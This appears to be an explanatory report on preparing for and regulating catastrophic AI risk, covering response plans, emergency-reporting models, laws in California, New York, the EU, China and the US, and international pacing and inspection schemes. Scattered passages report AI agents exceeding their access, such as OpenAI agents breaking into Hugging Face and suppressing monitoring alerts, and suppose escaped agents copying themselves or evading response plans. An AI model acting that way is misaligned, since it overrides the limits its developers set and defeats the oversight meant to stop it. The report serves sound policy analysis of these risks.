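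The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. In this invented case, the developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut the agent down, and would also switch off the same model for all of its own customers. The cloud company plans to wait for a court order before cutting off a paying customer. A group of hospitals plans to use the developer's model to trace the damage from any cyberattack. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the agent running and take away the hospitals' main tool for dealing with it.

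The organisations would revise their plans and practise them in drills. The panel would then update its scenarios based on what went wrong in the drills and in real incidents.

Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own conditions were met. Because the pledges failed in the experiment, the bond looks like one of the most important parts of the proposal. But a company could protect its money by setting conditions so extreme that they would never be met, so the panel would need to set minimum standards.

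The registry could fail in other ways. Mengesha warns that organisations might file plans they can't carry out or don't intend to, and that people might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, or officials might widen the scenarios to gain power. A basic version of the registry would need only some scenarios, a few willing organisations, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. That seems cheap enough for one country to try without waiting for other countries.

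### Emergency rules in health and nuclear power

Other fields have already agreed some of these rules. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and, if it must be reported, another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The government must report the outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread to other countries, or it could well lead to limits on travel or trade. Officials don't have to identify the disease or estimate how many people it might kill.

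Governments sometimes miss these deadlines. On January 1, 2020, the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied two days later, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the regulations still lags behind their promises, and takes this as a reason to start practising early.

Nuclear regulators rate accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. When one government reports a level 5 accident, others know roughly how severe it is. But early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later, about a thousandfold increase in severity. A scale like this is useful for describing an accident, but governments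 shouldn't let the first rating decide how strongly they respond.

In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for power and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Each agency regularly brings its sector's owners and operators together, so they already know whom to contact in an emergency.

These arrangements would need to change for AI. An AI failure could affect power, water and hospitals at once, and it may be unclear whether the failure is an accident, a crime or an attack. Health and nuclear officials built up trust over decades, often after disasters, but Mengesha argues that AI governance needs this capacity before its first disaster.

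The health rule could still be a good model for reporting. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Under a version of the health rule, this event would have to be reported within three days, even though the harm was slight, because it would count as unexpected and cross-border.

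### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which tested how well companies could detect an AI failure, tell others about it and learn from it.

Agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, so detection was weak. A response plan that begins with an alert may never start if an agent can suppress that alert. Cloud companies and possible victims should therefore keep their own records, which a developer's agents can't easily change, and have a quick way to raise the alarm.

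Notification is harder to judge because there was no agreed standard for it. Mengesha finds that AI has no shared vocabulary for failures that cross from one field to another and no agreed way to escalate them. A nuclear regulator could have given an accident a provisional severity level on the first day, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had no equivalent scale for telling governments whether the incident was a minor intrusion or the start of something worse.

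The companies did better at learning from the incident, since OpenAI published reports on it. But if California's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its losses of control during testing, so other developers couldn't learn from the rest.

It was also an easy test, because the direct damage was modest and both companies could still call on outside experts. A successful response to one break-in doesn't show that anyone could handle hundreds at once.

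### Measuring a society's ability to cope

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controls on AI models will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people can build powerful systems without safeguards. They therefore argued that society should also avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage. For cyberattacks, this could mean deterring attackers, using AI to find and fix software flaws, and keeping backups.

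Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could do this. They group their indicators under three headings:

| | What it covers | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
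| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover straight after a shock | Security specialists, speed of software repairs | Emergency services, stocks of medicine |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce the risk | Training, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The same model could do much more damage in one country than in another. Suppose criminals use AI to exploit a software flaw that affects 1,000 hospitals in each of two countries. The first country had patched 90% of them before the attack and restores the rest in two days, so it loses 200 hospital-days of service. The second had patched half and takes ten days to restore the rest, so it loses 5,000 hospital-days. A developer that tested only its model would miss this 25-fold difference.

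Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They concluded that the country might benefit from better medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening of purchases that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and stronger government cybersecurity. But they had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they couldn't say whether Australia was adequately prepared. Some of the suggested indicators are rough. For example, the number of people using GitHub, a website for sharing code, is a poor guide to how many security specialists a country has available. The trial didn't cover loss of control, where it would be even harder to know what to measure.

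### How prepared governments are

Some governments keep a national risk register, similar to the ones companies use. Britain's 2023 edition listed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden emergency. The register gives each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a power failure, a reasonable worst-case scenario with a likelihood and an impact. Chronic risks have no such scenario, so listing AI as one draws attention to it but doesn't give emergency planners anything specific to rehearse.

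The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. For each of 22 indicators, it judged whether a country had "relatively stable" arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
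| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what AI systems may do and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

About 16 countries could monitor risks reasonably well, but only about six had a stable way to report incidents and near misses. Governments without one will find it hard to learn from each other's mistakes. The true position could be better or worse, because some governments keep emergency plans secret and others publish plans they have never tested. The sample also isn't representative, since 13 of the 24 countries are rich. The conference is based in China and several AI companies contributed to the report, though a Cambridge researcher was one of its three leaders.

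### A hotline with no agreed threshold

The United States and China have started to address cross-border notification. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House version has "SI incidents" instead, using Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

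The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let either country quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what would happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

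A hotline could prevent a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent escaped and started breaking into Chinese power stations, a prompt call might persuade the Chinese government that the US government hadn't ordered it. But the Chinese government would have reason to doubt the call, because a government that really was attacking could say the same thing. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would make an urgent warning more believable, because each side would know what an honest report from the other normally looked like.

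Someone also has to decide when to call. Before the September agreement, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that support from national leaders would create only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The two countries could start with a rule like the one in health, which doesn't require them to agree on how dangerous an incident is before reporting it.

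### Planning against a capable adversary

Sceptics can object that none of this would stop the most dangerous AI systems, because a system far more capable than people might read the response plans and prepare a way round each one. Mengesha doesn't claim that a registry would solve this problem, and accepts that prevention is still the most valuable investment against existential risk.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe from an AI system that people could stop with a good response, and a 0.1% chance of one from a system they couldn't stop. A response that works half the time cuts the total risk from 1.1% to 0.6%. But if only the second kind of system could cause extinction, the risk of extinction stays at 0.1%. If having a response plan made developers confident enough to relax their safeguards, and this doubled the risk from the second kind of system, the total would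 still fall to 0.7%, but the risk of extinction would rise to 0.2%. Governments should fund response with new money, not money taken from prevention, and shouldn't let developers use a response plan as a reason to relax their safeguards.

The objection is weaker for an AI system that escapes before it is capable enough to win. Suppose such a system would need 30 days to gather the money and computing power to become unstoppable. Governments and cloud companies would permanently lose control if they took 40 days to agree on what to do, but they could shut the system down in time if they had practised their plan and took five.

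Some preparations, such as manual controls and food reserves, are useful even if the AI system knows about them. The organisations' detailed response plans should stay confidential, as Mengesha allows, and should preferably be stored on computers that AI agents can't reach.

An AI system could copy itself in minutes, so even a good response plan could be too slow if it began with a meeting. Operators would need authority in advance to disconnect a suspicious system without asking anyone. They would sometimes disconnect a harmless one, which would disrupt the hospitals and businesses relying on it.

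## What do laws require?

A power company can disconnect an AI system from its own equipment, but a government needs legal authority to shut down someone else's model. A bill in the US House would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Most existing laws rely much more on developers to assess themselves. The laws and proposals differ mainly in what counts as catastrophic, who sets the limit, who checks, and who can stop a model.

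### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

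The threshold of fifty deaths is far below the 10 million in Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe. The definition therefore includes the largest disasters, but it doesn't require more care over them than over those that just meet the threshold. It also excludes harm that accumulates across smaller incidents. A thousand incidents that each killed ten people would kill 10,000, but none would count as catastrophic.

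SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and check thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they use, whether they use outside assessors, how they protect model weights, and how they manage risks from using models internally. They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

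The law makes a developer's published framework binding, but the developer still chooses the risk limit. One developer could accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another 0.01%, and both would comply if they published their frameworks and followed them. A developer could also weaken its framework, much as Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

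The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, a developer saved $2 billion a year by leaving out a safeguard. If it had promised that safeguard in its framework, the state would have to prove at least 2,000 violations a year to cancel the saving. SB 53 does not let any official block a release.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, many of which might not have met that test.

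New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law. Its 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could have decided that a company's limit was too loose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and follows California's SB 53. It is tougher than SB 53 in some ways, because developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can cost $3 million each, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as a developing harmonised approach among the states.

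### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines the harm it is meant to prevent more broadly. A "systemic risk" is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk.

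The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice (2025) sets out one way to meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

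For each danger, the developer writes criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These normally divide the risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier it hasn't reached. The developer may also add risk estimates to the tiers. It then leaves a safety margin, because tests may understate the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and people may get round the safeguards. The developer may continue to build, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

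Suppose a developer decides that its current safeguards are adequate until a model can solve 60% of a set of professional hacking problems (all figures here are invented). It thinks its tests could miss 8 percentage points of ability, and that better tools could add another 6 after release. With that 14-point margin, it has to strengthen its safeguards once a model scores 46%, so a model that scores 50% is over the limit. If the developer had started from 70%, the limit would have been 56% and the same model would have passed. The code requires the developer to justify its starting figure but doesn't set one.

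Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code accepts a one-word rating such as "moderate", a risk matrix in words, or a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros. A plain matrix therefore satisfies the code, even though it is weak at assessing rare and extreme losses.

The EU has much stronger enforcement powers than California. Developers that follow the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They usually also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The developer makes the first judgement about acceptable risk, but the Commission can overrule it by asking the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model,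 and can fine it for refusing.

### China

Chinese rules from 2023 require companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the assessments concentrate on content, such as political material, discrimination and false information. The rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public, so they don't cover an agent that escapes during testing.

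A separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, deals more directly with catastrophe. A national standards committee published the second version in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It covers risks such as loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and grades risks by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

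The closest Chinese equivalent to a company safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A developer can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and has to control who uses the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Assessors place a model in a zone by considering the setting in which it will run, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

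A model could therefore move from green to yellow without retraining if its developer gave it access to laboratory equipment. This improves on thresholds based only on test scores. But developers apply the framework themselves, and Ziosi and colleagues list it among independent proposals, separately from the work of governments.

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which isn't official policy either, recommends similar precautions against harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse. It calls on developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and make sure people can take over from a system or shut it down.

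### What Washington does without a law

The US federal government has no comparable law for frontier AI, but it does hold back models. In August, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) said the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Executive Order 14409 had set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities within an otherwise voluntary system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Federal officials have some of the power that California's officials lack, but developers can't read the standard they have to meet, and the public can't tell whether it is strict.

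On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws or regulations. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

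The Accord resembles ordinary corporate governance, in which managers run the controls, auditors check them and the board supervises. The Accord could help if the auditors are independent. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with a standard, and under the Accord the companies still police themselves.

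### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid rules that vary by state. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in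 place, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to it. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model without having told developers in advance what would be acceptable.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. The approval requirement matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers finish 20 models a year and officials can review only 12. The other eight would have to wait for approval, whereas they would be released without a review if officials could only block models.

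The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

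The draft also covers AI that speeds up AI research. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other law or proposal described here would regulate the pace of development as directly.

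The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. If AI advances at twice its earlier rate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. In the example from Anthropic's policy, the earlier rate is ninefold progress a year, so three years' worth would be a 729-fold gain. Evaluators would then begin work on models far more capable than the ones Congress had in mind.

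### Borrowing from reactors and germ laboratories

A congressional paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a common hazard scale modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

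Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and facilities. They would check safeguards while developers were still building a model, but stay out of content moderation and business decisions. AI for high-risk military missions would need independent testing before use, and contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

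A shared scale would let outsiders compare one company's thresholds with another's, which they currently can't do. But the analogy with nuclear facilities and biology laboratories is weaker on measurement. The Department of Energy can categorise a nuclear facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds, and a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is studying. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger so directly, and the danger changes when a customer connects the model to new tools. Officials also know which air filters and protective suits to require for a deadly virus, but they have no equally reliable list of safeguards against loss of control of an AI.

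The paper proposes stronger safeguards for more dangerous AI systems, but it doesn't propose a level of danger above which nobody may build them. It also doesn't specify whether examiners could stop a release themselves.

This table compares the main laws and proposals:

| | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer | Developer; the state enforces the published framework | Developer |
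| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer, subject to review | Developer, outside evaluators and the Commission | Developer or Commission |
| China's 2023 rules | Regulators, mainly for content | Company and regulators | Regulators, for public services |
| Shanghai and Concordia framework | Developer, guided by its red and yellow lines | Developer | Developer |
| White House Accord | Companies | Companies, their boards and outside evaluators | Companies |
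| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | Federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator, through approvals | Independent organisations | Federal regulator |
| SAFE AI draft | Federal government | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary |
| Congressional paper | Federal agencies | Federal examiners | Not specified |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules require self-assessment, but only the EU gives a public authority the power to withdraw a model. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would move the decision about acceptable risk to the government. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a veto but let others set most of the standards.

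### Objections to regulating now

Many critics think governments would be writing standards before anyone knows how to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier federal proposal, points out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even AI that helps with cyberattacks and weapons. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, is also cautious. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with industry on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

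A standard can also become outdated. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after two years developers could match a model at that limit with a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. The state has to review its definitions every year for this reason, but the legislature has to pass any change.

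This is a good argument against putting detailed test scores in a statute. It is a weaker argument against requiring incident reports, access for inspectors or a power to halt a model in an emergency, because none of these depends on an agreed test. The Institute for Security and Technology worries mainly that Congress could cancel state laws before the federal system works, leaving a gap in which neither protects anyone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. The three December proposals avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place.

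Regulation could also end up serving the companies it is meant to control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law. In June, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency alone was not enough and that complying with federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from liability. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

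The danger of capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, since leaving the rules to companies gives them even more influence. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. But all three December proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Japan's nuclear authorities had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima. Examiners who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook, so an agency would need to rotate them and let other officials review their findings.

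Another objection is that safety rules will delay useful technology. At the earlier figures of $10,000 per person for a year's delay and $10 million for a life, a two-month review would cost about $1,700 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 6,000. A review of a model that could transform the economy might well pass that test. A review of a minor update almost certainly wouldn't, though it would also hold up far less of value. This supports limiting mandatory reviews to the most capable models, as Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends. Some safety rules may even speed up adoption. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that AI won't spread through the British economy if people don't trust it.

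Governments may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Microsoft argues that governments can build on methods that companies and outside researchers already use, while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save time, but officials would still need enough skill to notice when a company's preferred test was too easy.

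Expertise doesn't help much without legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, yet the Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers to access models, and to stop them, among ten gaps in British protection. The SAFE AI draft could create the opposite problem in the United States, because the commerce secretary would have emergency powers long before most of the new evaluation system was running. The secretary might then have to rely mainly on the developer's own tests when deciding whether to halt a model.

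## Can countries manage the risk together?

A national regulator can stop a dangerous model only in its own country. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, a country that banned its own developer would still face a 3.9% yearly chance of catastrophe from the other four. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) likewise concludes that single countries struggle to constrain AI effectively, though none can escape its effects.

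Slowing down alone also puts whoever does it at a disadvantage. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, because those tools don't yet exist.

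### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or go slowly. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 20 points and the other loses 20. A catastrophe would cost each country 200 points. Its probability is 2% if both go slowly, 10% if one races and 18% if both race. This table gives the expected result for country A, then for country B:

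| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | −4, −4 | −40, 0 |
| A races | 0, −40 | −36, −36 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (0 instead of −4) or races (−36 instead of −40). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −36, although both would prefer the −4 they would get if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scribner (2026) uses the term in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* for AI companies that would all benefit from slowing down together.

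Suppose the countries agree to go slowly and admit inspectors. If the inspectors catch a country racing in secret, the other country starts racing too, and both get −36. If they don't, the cheat gets 0. With a chance q of being caught, cheating is worth −36q on average and honesty is worth −4, so cheating is worse than honesty once q is above one in nine. The threat to race is believable because a country that finds its rival racing does better by joining in.

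The inspections have to be much better if a government thinks the prize is larger or the danger smaller:

| What the government believes | Cheating stops paying if the chance of getting caught is above |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 11% |
| The lead is worth 100 points, not 20 | 72% |
| Every chance of catastrophe is a tenth as large | 85% |

Convincing governments of the danger can therefore partly make up for weak inspections. If one country racing alone created a 15% chance of catastrophe, its payoff would be −10, and neither country would want to start. Each would still race if it thought the other was racing, so the inspectors' main job would be to reassure each country that the other was not.

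### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

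The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let the evaluators confirm that it is safe. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

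The second step resembles a scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause some of its work, and the others would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. A developer could then report a dangerous result without giving its rivals a chance to overtake it. But all developers would have a reason to prefer tests their models could pass.

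*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Companies that agree on a pace could also use the agreement to protect their position.

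Amodei's second essay, in November, goes some way towards meeting this objection by asking for legislation based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit stops AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
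- The government paces the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January.

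Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waits from now on | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
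| 60–90-day waits from now on | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic is still doing research, so the training run will start later but with better methods. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain the modest effect of waiting periods similarly in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. During each wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

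All these figures come from the same speculative model of how AI will speed up research, so they could be badly wrong. But none of these measures comes close to gaining the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

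Anthropic's delay is therefore useful mainly as practice and as a signal. Compulsory waits for every American company would do more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that they might also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to draw on. A company could still weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none was significant enough to require a wait. Embedded evaluators would have to challenge that argument.

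Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the US has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead would last. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the race allowed.

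### An agency with inspectors

A slowdown lasting years would need someone to check that both sides were complying. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2023, The Elders, a group of former leaders then chaired by Robinson, called for global arrangements modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

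Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. In return, they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. An AI agency could offer a similar bargain: countries would declare their large data centres and admit inspectors in exchange for access to advanced AI.

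Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without learning secrets. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, but they didn't need to know how the factory built its missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes this case and analyses 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, countries inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as two-party treaties, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

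They recommend a new agency that continuously monitors electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. Suppose a data centre's operator declares enough chips to use 60 megawatts, but the site draws 100. The agency would ask what is using the other 40, and could discover an undeclared training run while it was still in progress.

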